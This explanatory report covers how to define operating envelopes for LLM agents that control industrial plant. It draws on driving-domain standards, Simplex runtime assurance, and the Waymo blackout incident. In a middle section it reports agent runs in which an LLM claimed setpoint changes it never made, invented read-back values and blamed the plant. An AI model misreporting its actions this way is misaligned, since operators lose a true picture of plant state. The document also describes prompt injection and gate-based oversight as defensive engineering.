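# Defining an operational envelope for general-purpose AI models in industrial settings

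## Operating limits in industry, and what a general-purpose model changes

An operating envelope states the limits within which a system may run and what must happen when it reaches them. Engineers write one for almost everything they install in a plant, which here means the physical system under control, such as a power network, a treatment works or a warehouse. A pump has a maximum flow, a boiler has a maximum pressure, and their automatic controllers have specified input and output ranges.

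A general-purpose model is an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), that can do many tasks it wasn't specifically designed for. It can read a shift report, work out a plan and call software tools that act on equipment. These models come without specified operating ranges, but researchers have begun connecting them to industrial equipment, so someone has to decide what to use in place of the missing specification.

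### One controller and its specification

In a gas tank whose pressure should stay near 6 bar, a sensor measures the pressure. A controller compares the reading with the setpoint, or target value, and opens or closes a valve that vents gas. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this arrangement of sensor, controller and actuator (the valve) as a control loop.

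The specification of such a loop is short. With invented but ordinary numbers, it might read as follows:

- **Input range:** the sensor covers 0 to 12 bar.
- **Output limits:** the valve can stand anywhere from 0 to 100 percent open.
- **Rate of change:** the valve moves by at most 5 percentage points a second.
- **Response time:** the controller recalculates ten times a second.
- **Action on failure:** if the signal or the power fails, a spring opens the valve and the tank vents to a safe place.

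The specification even covers a broken wire. In the common 4–20 milliamp signal, the lowest valid reading is 4 milliamps, so a broken wire, which reads zero, cannot be mistaken for low pressure. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recommends such signals in its guidance on control systems, along with a response to each fault that engineers define beforehand. An engineer can test every line of this specification, largely because the controller reads one number and produces another.

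### The layers above it

Supervisory control software sits above the individual loops, monitoring many of them and sending them setpoints. Networks spread over a wide area, such as water mains and power lines, use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), while a single site such as a refinery more often has a distributed control system. According to NIST, loops at both levels run in cycles of milliseconds to minutes, and engineers program SCADA software with the acceptable range of each variable and the response to a reading outside it.

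Operators watch the screens, change setpoints and answer alarms. An alarm has no effect on the plant unless an operator acts on it, and HSE assumes that even in a well-designed system the operator will fail to take the right action one time in ten. With exceptional care over training and alarm design, that might improve to one in a hundred.

The last automatic layer is the safety system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves. It is often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a control failure does not also disable the protection. When a measurement crosses a threshold, the safety system trips the plant, which means it shuts the plant down or otherwise forces it into a safe state. It may also contain interlocks, which block commands that could start a hazard, whether they come from a person or a computer. An interlock is an old example of a gate, which is an automatic check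 that allows, blocks or replaces a proposed action before it takes effect.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive lets a plant claim no better than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about eleven years) for ordinary process control. A plant that claims a lower rate has to treat the equipment as safety-related and prove its reliability under a grading scheme called safety integrity levels.

### Normal range, trip point, safe limit

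People often run these together. For the tank, the numbers might be:

| Pressure | What it is | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5–6.5 bar | Normal operating range | The control loop works unaided |
| 7 bar | High alarm | An operator looks for the cause and corrects it |
| 8.5 bar | Trip point | The safety system shuts the gas inlet |
| 9.5 bar | Relief valve setting | The valve lifts mechanically |
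| 10 bar | Safe operating limit | Beyond this the vessel may fail |

The trip point has to be well below the safe limit because shutdown takes time. Suppose the pressure is rising by 0.1 bar a second and the inlet takes 8 seconds to close after the trip. If the trip is set at 8.5 bar, the pressure peaks at 9.3 bar. A trip set at 9.9 bar would let the pressure reach 10.7 bar, above the vessel's limit, even though the trip worked as designed.

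US law, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals to document two sets of limits. The outer set is the safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperature, pressure and flow. The inner set is the operating limits, which the operating procedures must give along with the consequences of deviating from them and the steps that correct or avoid a deviation. Plants get this wrong quite often. Safety consultants Jim Klein and Jim Thompson report in Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* that some sites document only one set of limits and don't make clear which it is. Others treat their alarm settings as the limits, though engineers choose many of those settings for product quality.

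### A learned controller with one job

Google's data center cooling system came between the pressure loop and the general-purpose model. In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators applied by hand. The operators found this too much work. By August 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picked the one that would use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints.

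Each action passed several checks before it reached the equipment. The software discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked its choice against constraints the operators had written. The data center's local control system then checked the instruction against its own constraints. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the plant would return smoothly to conventional rules. If the AI system broke a constraint, it failed over automatically to a neutral state. Google also kept the system within a narrow operating regime, which reduced the savings, though they still averaged around 30 percent.

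Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe such limits in more detail in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They ran a similar algorithm at two commercial sites with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, and reduced energy use by about 9 and 13 percent. The controller's output was a list of twelve values. For one site they list each value's range, such as 40 to 52°F for a chiller's temperature setpoint, 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute for condenser water, and zero to three for the number of chillers running. Fifty-nine constraints applied to these outputs, and the software could guarantee that all were met by excluding forbidden combinations from the options it evaluated.

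Another 24 constraints applied to what the sensors would read afterwards, which no one can guarantee. For an upper limit, the controller kept an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

Here u is the limit, μ is the average of ten neural networks' predictions of the highest reading over the next 15 minutes, σ is the spread of those predictions, and α is a caution factor that the team set to 1. With a limit of 45°F and an average prediction of 44.2°F, an action passes if the spread is 0.5°F and fails if it is 1°F. The more the networks disagree, the further below the limit their average prediction has to be.

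Writing the list of limits was hard, even though the AI had only one objective and twelve outputs. Facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to specify every limit mathematically in advance. Some constraints conflicted and left no permitted action, in which case the building reverted to its rule-based controller. It also reverted if the AI overstepped a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, or if staff on either side disliked what they saw. Some limits were so tight that the rule-based controller broke them too.

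### What a general-purpose model changes

General-purpose models are appealing largely because they need less of this preparation. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) describes controllers that take instructions in plain language, read telemetry and documents, and adapt to a revised procedure without anyone rewriting the control algorithm. *From Detection to Action* (2026) uses LLM agents to coordinate fault recovery in process plants without large task-specific datasets. But this flexibility also removes the places where an engineer would have specified a numerical limit.

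The clearest change a general-purpose model brings is in its inputs. A pressure reading outside the range of 0 to 12 bar indicates a fault, but a maintenance note has no such range to check it against. The note may be out of date, concern a different tank, or contain words that the model follows as an instruction. Attackers exploit the model's tendency to follow such words through prompt injection, which the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, list as a risk in guidance on industrial AI that they wrote with seven other agencies.

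The model's outputs are tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something, so what it can do depends on which tools people have connected to it. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) reports 14 live runs of an LLM agent on industrial air-handling equipment, in which every setpoint change had to pass a safety layer. The layer rejected 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen of those targeted a setpoint that was off limits for that run, nine would have exceeded a cap on cumulative change, and one was too large a step. Eleven of the fifteen were for the chilled-water setpoint, which, according to the plant's recorded knowledge, should be adjusted together with a supply-air setpoint. There may well have been a sound engineering reason for those eleven commands, even though the agent was not permitted to make the changes.

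A general-purpose model also has no fixed task. Google's controller could only minimize energy use, but an operator can make a general-purpose model a scheduler or a fault-finder with a one-sentence instruction. Each job brings different tools and hazards, so tests on one are weak evidence about how the model will behave in another.

An LLM can also give different answers to the same question, because engineers usually build some randomness into its output, as CISA and ASD's ACSC point out. The pressure controller will move the valve the same way whenever it gets the same readings from the same starting state, so one test is enough for each case, whereas one test of an LLM shows only one of the answers it might give. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of the field, cites inconsistent reasoning and numerical errors as further reasons to distrust an LLM placed directly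 in a control loop.

Response time also limits what a model can control. In the tank example, a model that took 30 seconds to reply would let the pressure climb 3 bar, from the top of the normal range to the relief valve's setting. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) sensibly concludes that the physics of the process determines how much time is available. A cloud model can handle slow supervisory decisions that allow tens of seconds, while conventional control runs the fast loop. Using a cloud model also makes the plant dependent on a network connection and on the supplier's service commitments.

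That supplier will release new versions of the model. The US chemical safety rule, written with equipment such as pumps and valves in mind, offers a way to classify such changes. An employer may swap a part without a formal review if it is a "replacement in kind", which eCFR defines as one that satisfies the design specification. Any other change requires a written procedure that covers its technical basis, its effect on safety and who must authorize it. A general-purpose model has no such design specification for its successor to satisfy. By the rule's logic, every new version is therefore a change to the plant that needs the written procedure, even when the supplier presents it as an improvement.

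### A working definition

If the model cannot supply limits of its own, they have to go around it. A behavioral envelope is an operating envelope for a general-purpose model. It sets limits on conditions, plant states, actions, authority and evidence, and it states a required response at each boundary. An action may take effect only while all five hold. For a model that may adjust the setpoint of the tank, an envelope could look like this:

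| Limit on | Illustrative limit | Required response at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Normal running, no maintenance under way, a model version that the site has tested | The model gives advice only |
| Plant states | Pressure between 5.5 and 6.5 bar | Conventional control takes over and returns the setpoint to 6 bar |
| Actions | Setpoint between 5.8 and 6.2 bar, in steps of at most 0.1 bar, with at most 0.2 bar of total movement per shift | A gate blocks the command and records it |
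| Authority | The model may move this setpoint alone, but needs approval to start or stop equipment | The command waits for an operator, and silence counts as refusal |
| Evidence | Two sensors agree within 0.1 bar, and both readings are under 10 seconds old | The gate refuses the command until good readings return |

The trip is not in the table because the model has no access to it. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings.

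Several of these limits have precedents in other fields. Developers of automated vehicles specify the conditions a vehicle is designed to work in, called its operational design domain. In control engineering, the Simplex architecture switches control of the plant to a simpler, trusted controller before safety is lost. In reinforcement learning research, shields block actions that could lead to a violation.

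Limits on evidence have a less settled history, but the runs in *Narrow and Deep* are a good argument for them. In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that had not happened. In one, it issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back from the equipment. It noticed twice that the setpoint had not moved, and both times attributed this to the plant. The safety layer could not have caught the false reports because there was no command to refuse. An operator who relied on them would have been wrong about the state of the plant for most of a morning. An envelope should therefore also require that any change be confirmed from the equipment's own record.

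### What an envelope is not

Developers train models to be honest, careful and willing to accept correction, which affects what a model is likely to propose. An operational envelope limits what can take effect, whatever the model proposes, and must still work when the training fails.

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model. A supplier can close the account of a customer who breaks the policy, but the policy cannot physically stop a valve from opening.

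A benchmark score is the most likely of these to be mistaken for an operating limit, because it is a number. It describes average performance on a set of test questions. A model that is right 99 percent of the time and decides every five minutes, as the cooling controller did, makes 288 decisions a day and gets about three of them wrong. Most of those errors might be harmless, but the score does not show which ones are. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that strong benchmark results for a model do not establish that the whole system stays within its constraints or fails safely. It recommends that engineers seek assurance for the system instead of trying to make the model its trusted core.

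The quality of the model still matters. HSE expects even ordinary process control to be good enough that its failures do not trigger the protective system more often than the designers allowed for, because the protection could fail each time it is needed. The same reasoning applies to a gate. A layer that must refuse 25 commands out of 61 is working as intended, but it is needed very often, and a better model would send it fewer commands that it has to refuse.

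## Limits on conditions: the operational design domain

The first row of the tank's envelope limits the conditions in which the model may act. Developers of automated vehicles have the most practice at writing such limits. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated system is "specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this wording from J3016, a driving automation standard from the engineering society SAE International. The conditions can include weather, location, time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

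### What an ODD lists

A separate standard, ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), gives developers a hierarchy of attributes to fill in. Scenery is everything that stays in place, including the road surface, lanes, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, lighting and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

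For each attribute, the developer can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another. A hypothetical ODD might include motorways with marked lanes, exclude snowfall, and allow rain above 5 millimeters an hour only at speeds below 80 km/h. The boundary has to be objective, so the developer should specify a rainfall rate rather than "heavy rain". ISO also lists temporary structures on the road as an attribute, and leaving one out can cause serious problems. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, off the state's freeways after what the company called construction zone encounters on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

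The ODD is a specification of the system. ISO distinguishes it from the target operational domain, which is the conditions where the system is meant to be used, and from the current operational domain, which is the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. For the gas tank, the ODD is normal running with a tested model. The target domain is everything that happens to the tank in a year, including shutdowns, sensor replacements and power dips. The site needs a fallback for any conditions in the target domain that the ODD does not cover.

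### Leaving the domain

An ODD exit happens when current conditions cross the ODD's boundary. Some component has to detect this, but ISO 34503 doesn't cover monitoring, so a developer can follow the standard and still build a vehicle that doesn't detect when it leaves its ODD.

What happens when a vehicle leaves its ODD depends on its level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a later edition of J3016, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. If that person doesn't respond, the vehicle falls back on something cruder, such as stopping in its lane. At level 4 the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, usually a stable stop somewhere a crash is unlikely. A level 5 vehicle would have an unlimited ODD and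 so could never leave it.

At 0.1 bar a second, the tank's pressure rises from the top of its normal range to the trip point in 20 seconds. An operator who is busy with something else can't take over in that time, so the fallback has to be the tank's conventional controller.

ISO also calls for tests inside the ODD, at its boundary, and outside it, to check that the system can't be misused in situations it wasn't built for. For the tank, that would mean starting maintenance during a test and checking that the model switches to only giving advice.

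### Can a general-purpose model have an ODD?

There is a simple argument that it can't:

1. An ODD needs a complete list of the conditions that matter.
2. A general-purpose model accepts any text.
3. Text can bring in any condition at all, so no list is complete.

The first premise is a stricter requirement than vehicle engineers apply. ISO states that no practical ODD covers everything that can occur in the target domain, so it calls for an objective boundary and a fallback. A car's camera also accepts any image, and nobody has listed every object that might fall off a truck. But a car can brake for an object it doesn't recognize because the object is visibly in the way, whereas a language model gets no such warning when it misreads a sentence. An incomplete list is therefore more dangerous for the model, which is a reason to narrow its domain rather than go without one.

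The second premise is true of the model as the supplier sells it, but each site decides what inputs the model receives. The tank's model might receive only pressure readings, the current operating procedure and work orders from the maintenance system. This excludes most possible text, but a technician can still type anything into the work order's free-text box.

The third step is wrong because sentences are not the same as conditions. People can say in endless ways that someone is working on the tank, but a work permit is either open or not, and the permit register shows which. The argument holds only where the text is the only evidence of the condition.

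A better objection is that an ODD describes the conditions a system was designed for, and a general-purpose model has no design conditions for a gas tank. The site has to find out by testing where the model works, and the resulting ODD is a record of evidence that applies only to the version tested. This objection is correct, but a site can still have an ODD if it writes its own and renews it for each new version.

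### One ODD for each application

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), published by the security firm Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf accepts that nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose model across all its possible uses, because there are too many applications, each with its own risks. Khlaaf points out that safety engineers never attempt such an assessment for other systems. An aviation regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and no procedure exists for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf argues that an ODD should likewise be defined for each application of the model, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

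Khlaaf proposes five categories for describing such an application:

- **Application or domain:** one of 17 suggested fields, such as law, human health, or safety-critical systems and infrastructure.
- **Users and agents:** everyone involved, from end users to the people whose data trained the model, with nine possible roles for a "human in the loop".
- **Vector:** where a hazard enters or spreads, such as a sensor, the training data, the model or an interface.
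- **Protected characteristics:** age, disability, race and others, because harm from these models falls disproportionately on some groups.
- **Assets:** what the organization could lose, including data, money, equipment and staff.

Assessors work through the combinations and record each hazard they find. They rate its severity and likelihood, propose mitigations, and rate it again until no unacceptable risk remains. In Khlaaf's example, someone uses a skin cancer classifier on a skin tone that is poorly represented in its training data. Khlaaf rates this hazard as critical in severity and probable in frequency.

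Assessing a model for one application answers the argument that its uses are endless, because it gives assessors a finite job. The comparison with aircraft is weaker within that application. Aircraft designers choose wings for the speeds and loads the aircraft will meet, but Khlaaf points out that the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns, not what it learns. Khlaaf leaves open the problem of how to estimate likelihoods.

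The categories are also better suited to finding hazards before deployment than to detecting an ODD exit at three in the morning. "Safety-critical and infrastructure" doesn't change from one minute to the next. Khlaaf encourages organizations to add categories of their own, and an industrial site would need quite a few. For the tank, they might be:

| Condition to add | Illustrative limit | How the site checks it |
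|---|---|---|
| Plant mode | Normal running only | Mode signal and permit register |
| Surroundings | Outdoor temperature from −10 to 35°C, no storm warning | Thermometer and weather service |
| Data age | Pressure readings under 10 seconds old | Timestamps |
| Connection | The model replies within 30 seconds | Timer |
| Configuration | Tested model version, instructions and tools | Comparison with the approved record |
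| Documents | Current procedure, unambiguous work orders | Register for the revision, a person for the meaning |
| Human cover | An operator free to take over within two minutes | Roster and number of open requests |

### Drawing the boundary from data

Most of those limits are separate ranges, but conditions often matter in combination. Suppose a pumping station has run at high flow in warm weather and at low flow in frost. Separate ranges for flow and temperature would also allow high flow in frost, even though nobody has seen the station handle that combination.

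Aviation has the same difficulty, since an aircraft's landing speed, for example, depends on weather and visibility. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies the idea of an ODD to any AI-based system and to the machine learning components inside it. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) note that experts can often state the range of each variable but find the relations between variables almost impossible to define in advance. Their team at the German Aerospace Center therefore derives the ODD's boundary from recorded data.

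Each recorded condition from inside the domain becomes an anchor point. Its affinity, a measure of closeness, is 1 at the point itself and falls toward 0 with distance. For a new condition x, the method combines the affinities to all N anchor points:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A condition x counts as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. For example, if two anchor points have affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest are too far away to matter, α is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which passes a threshold of 0.7. Engineers use held-out records to set the threshold, based on how often they will tolerate wrongly excluding a good condition. If a condition known to be outside scores too high, the method repeatedly shrinks the reach of whichever anchor point contributes most until the score is low enough.

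For the pumping station, high flow in frost would be far from every anchor point, so the method would place it outside the domain, which is the cautious choice. But the records only show the conditions in which the station has operated, and someone still has to decide which of those were acceptable. A plant that ran for years with a faulty valve would supply many anchor points from operation with that fault. The method also needs every condition to be a number on a continuous scale, so it cannot represent a work order.

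### The ODD as one layer of three

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, agree that no one can list all the failures of an LLM agent at design time, but they still give the agent an ODD and add one check before it and another after it. These three layers are ordered by when the information they need becomes available. The first compares the agent's plan with its instructions and the rules, which requires no observation of the world. The second uses an estimate of the current state from sensors to check whether the agent is inside its ODD. The third monitors and corrects the action as it happens.

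Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract, under which it delivers its guarantee with a stated probability if its assumption holds. That guarantee is the next layer's assumption. In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the ODD layer blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim, so the layer allows the trip with a speed limit. The layer can also restrict the robot's tools, its level of autonomy and how long it may act before the next check.

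Their ODD covers physical layout, sensing and context, as a vehicle's might, and adds governance (who may authorize what) and social norms. Governance is useful in industry because an open permit or a locked-out pump changes what people may do, even when the pressure readings stay the same.

If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then the chance that all three hold is at least

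p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each guarantee has a 99 percent chance of holding, the formula gives a lower bound of 97 percent for all of them holding together. The cooling controller makes 288 decisions a day, so that bound would still allow some guarantee to fail in almost nine of them. Nobody yet has trustworthy values to put into the formula. Bensalem and colleagues explain that each step an LLM takes depends on earlier ones, so standard statistical bounds don't apply. For now, the contracts are more useful for finding missing checks than for calculating risk.

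### Conditions that no instrument can read

A thermometer measures temperature independently of the model, with a known error. Subtracting a reading's timestamp from the current time gives its age. A gate can compare either number with a limit.

A work order might read "Isolate the north tank before the afternoon delivery" at a site with two tanks on its north side and deliveries at one and four o'clock. Software can confirm that the order is open, signed and current, but no instrument can establish which tank the technician meant. Software can also require an equipment number, which would catch a missing number but not a wrong one.

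Measuring how close the order is to earlier, clear ones doesn't solve this. "Isolate tank 4" and "Do not isolate tank 4" have nearly the same wording but opposite meanings, and Bensalem and colleagues report that no one has a suitable measure of distance for meaning. A second language model could judge whether the order is ambiguous, and would probably catch many unclear ones. But it would need an ODD of its own, which is why Christensen and colleagues left learned detectors out of their method.

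The site could replace the text box with a form with fields for the tank number, the action and the time. This turns much of the problem into something a gate can check, but gives up some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive. For any remaining text, the safest rule is to treat an unclear order as outside the ODD and ask its author to clarify, which works well as long as the author answers.

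### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles were designed to handle dark signals by treating them as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote human agent that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

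The company gave its regulator a fuller account the next month (Waymo, 2026). A total of 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo logged as needing outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion rather than dark signals.

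The city's side is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also speaks for the police, the fire department and the emergency dispatchers. Together the two filings give this sequence:

| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First signals go dark, and vehicles cope without notable trouble | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo vehicle out of the way | SFMTA |
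| 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and replies slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped vehicle, which delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about a vehicle blocking the way to a fire | SFMTA |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports | SFMTA |

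The accounts differ in places. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers moved a vehicle, while the city documented at least four. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 vehicles were there. The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but warns that its records can't clearly separate the vehicles' effects from those of the outage.

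The vehicles performed well on average. Even if every long stop is counted as a failure, they crossed more than four dark signals for each one, but this did little to help the ambulance.

### When one event moves the whole fleet

Waymo said its vehicles could handle a traffic light that had lost power. The problem was that hundreds of vehicles encountered dark signals on the same evening, which an ODD written for a single vehicle does not cover. ISO defines current conditions as those in the vehicle's immediate vicinity, and within that area a light disabled by a blown fuse looks the same as one disabled by a substation fault.

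A small staff can provide human fallback for a large fleet because each agent serves many vehicles. In February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). This works while requests are rare and unrelated. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose 800 vehicles each ask for help every two hours and each answer takes a minute. Seven agents can keep up. If a blackout makes each vehicle ask every eight minutes, the fleet needs 100 agents, and with 70 the queue grows by 30 requests in the first minute.

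The queue also worsens congestion, because every vehicle in it is stopped. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a jam could require freeing particular vehicles first. That is difficult for a system that treats each vehicle as independent.

The outage damaged the fallback in other ways too. It cut power at some of Waymo's own facilities, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it knocked out cellular networks. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency workers and spent most of the combined two hours and 36 minutes on hold. Stopping a vehicle to protect its passengers can also endanger everyone behind it.

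Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a company director told a city hearing in March 2026 that vehicles in a marked region need not contact remote assistance at dark lights. This shortens the queue by removing the human check during the kind of event that overloaded it. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the vehicles can manage without that check, although an unknown number had human confirmation. The change also addresses only blackouts.

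Then, in November 2026, several robotaxis caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets, and Waymo paused its San Francisco service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it withdrew its whole fleet there before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Using the forecast as a limit means giving up many rides, but vehicles can leave the domain while the roads are still passable and the agents aren't busy.

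An industrial operator could create the same problem by having one model supervise 40 pumping stations. If a storm took all of them outside their ODDs within minutes, the model would hand all 40 over to a control room with two operators. At six minutes per station, the operators would need two hours to deal with them all. Even without a queue, about four stations would not get proper attention if operators missed one alarm response in ten, as HSE assumes. The stations also cannot simply stop, as a car can, because stopping a pump in a storm may cause a flood.

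The envelope for those stations should therefore limit how many can depend on the same operators at once, and require stations to be handed back in stages when the forecast worsens. Each station's fallback has to be conventional control that works without a response from anyone. It has to take over while the water is still low enough for the pumps to handle, which is a limit on the state of the plant.

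## Limits on plant states: the Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance keeps a system safe during operation by monitoring an unverified component and overriding it when necessary. In the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, a trusted decision module switches from an advanced controller to a simpler baseline controller while the simpler one can still keep the plant safe. At a pumping station, for example, engineers must work out how high the water can get before the conventional baseline controller has to take over, and a device must check the level often enough to allow the switch in time.

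Simplex is attractive for general-purpose models because nobody has to understand how the advanced controller works. They do have to understand the plant.

### Using simplicity to control complexity

The computer scientist Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program, bubble sort, always sorts correctly, but can't prove it for a complicated fast one. They can still use the fast program if they put three simple protections around it:

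1. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any.
2. A check confirms that the result is in order.
3. A timer stops the wait if the fast program takes too long.

If the fast program's result is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead. Checking the result for a list of 1,000 items takes 999 comparisons, whereas bubble sort may need almost half a million. The final output is correct whatever replaces the fast program, even a person sorting by hand.

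A list is unusually easy to check, but often nobody can tell whether a command to a valve or a rudder is the right one. Sha's solution checks where the command would take the plant and rejects it if it might lead to instability. It accepts all other commands, even though some may be poor choices.

After major surgery, some patients control their own painkiller pump, and too much of the drug could kill them. Engineers can't verify what a patient will do, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button. Similarly, in aircraft, a flight guidance system too complex for the highest safety certification sends steering commands to an autopilot certified to that level. The Boeing 777 has a normal flight controller that is new, complex and efficient, and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller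 should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilize.

A site might prefer to run three different models and take a majority vote. Lecture slides on Sha's 2001 paper, Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, give a rough model of why this can disappoint. For a fixed running time, a program's reliability is

R = e^(−C/E)

where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent on getting it right. With C = 1 and E = 10, one program works 90.5 percent of the time. If three teams split the same effort, each program works only 74.1 percent of the time, and a majority is right 83.3 percent of the time. Suppose the site instead spends a fifth of the effort on a program with a tenth of the complexity, and the rest on the complex one. At least one of the two then works 99.4 percent of the time.

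These figures assume that programs fail independently and that a perfect check chooses between them. Sha concedes that neither is easy to achieve. Independence is especially doubtful for language models, since different suppliers train them on much of the same text.

### The recoverable region

In a Simplex design, the advanced controller runs the plant most of the time. At regular intervals, the decision module reads the plant's state and predicts what state the current command will put it in by the next check. The command goes ahead if the baseline controller could still keep the plant safe from that predicted state; otherwise, the baseline controller takes over.

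The recoverable region is the set of plant states from which the baseline controller can keep the plant safe from then on. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) puts no time limit on this requirement, because nobody knows in general how long the controller will need to overcome the plant's momentum.

A state can be safe without being recoverable. Foo compares the problem to a car approaching a wall, where braking just before impact is too late. The gas tank's trip point is below its safe limit for the same reason. With an inlet that takes 8 seconds to close and no relief valve, the recoverable region ends at 9.2 bar when the pressure is rising by 0.1 bar a second. If the pressure rises twice as fast, the region ends at 8.4 bar, so the decision module needs both the pressure and its rate of change as inputs.

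Now take a vehicle in a freight yard with a top speed of 4 m/s. Its baseline controller simply brakes, at 2 m/s². Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the standard formula for the distance it needs to stop:

d = v² / (2a) = 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 m

The decision module checks every 0.5 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 2 m. Because the vehicle needs 4 m to stop, the module must switch once the vehicle is within 6 m of an obstacle. If it waited at 5.9 m, the vehicle would have only 3.9 m left to brake at the next check.

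If the monitor checked only every 10 seconds, the vehicle could travel 40 m between checks, and the switching distance would be 44 m. Much of a busy yard is within 44 m of an obstacle. A language model may well need 10 seconds to reply, so the monitor has to check more often than the model replies. The model can plan a route slowly as long as a separate, fast program checks the distance.

Yang and colleagues prove by induction that this kind of switching always keeps the plant safe. Their decision module lets the advanced controller continue only if, under the current command, the plant cannot reach an unsafe state before the next check and will be in a recoverable state at that check. The plant starts in a recoverable state. If it is recoverable at one check, then by the next check either it is still recoverable or the baseline controller has taken over from a recoverable state.

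The hard part is finding the region. Yang and colleagues use a barrier certificate, which is a function B of the plant's state with three properties:

- B is above zero in every unsafe state.
- B is zero or less in every starting state.
- B can't rise above zero while the baseline controller is in charge.

A plant that starts with B at or below zero can therefore never become unsafe under the baseline controller. In the water tank example, the level must stay between 0 and 11 units. With the pump off, the region where B is at or below zero extends to about 10.97. With the pump running, it ends at 9, where the baseline controller has to stop the pump, and stopping it lets in one more unit of water. A level of 10 is fine with the pump off, but with the pump running the tank would reach 11, so the module has to check whether the pump is on.

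Certificates like this require equations for the plant. Foo notes that chemical processes typically have no precise plant model, so engineers may have to map the region by experiment.

Phan and colleagues also consider how to hand control back. In the traditional design, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. Their design returns control only when a simulation shows that no new switch is coming soon, or when the plant is well clear of the boundary, so that control doesn't keep alternating. With a language model, the site should also require a new plan before returning control, since the old one may be out of date.

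### Black-Box Simplex

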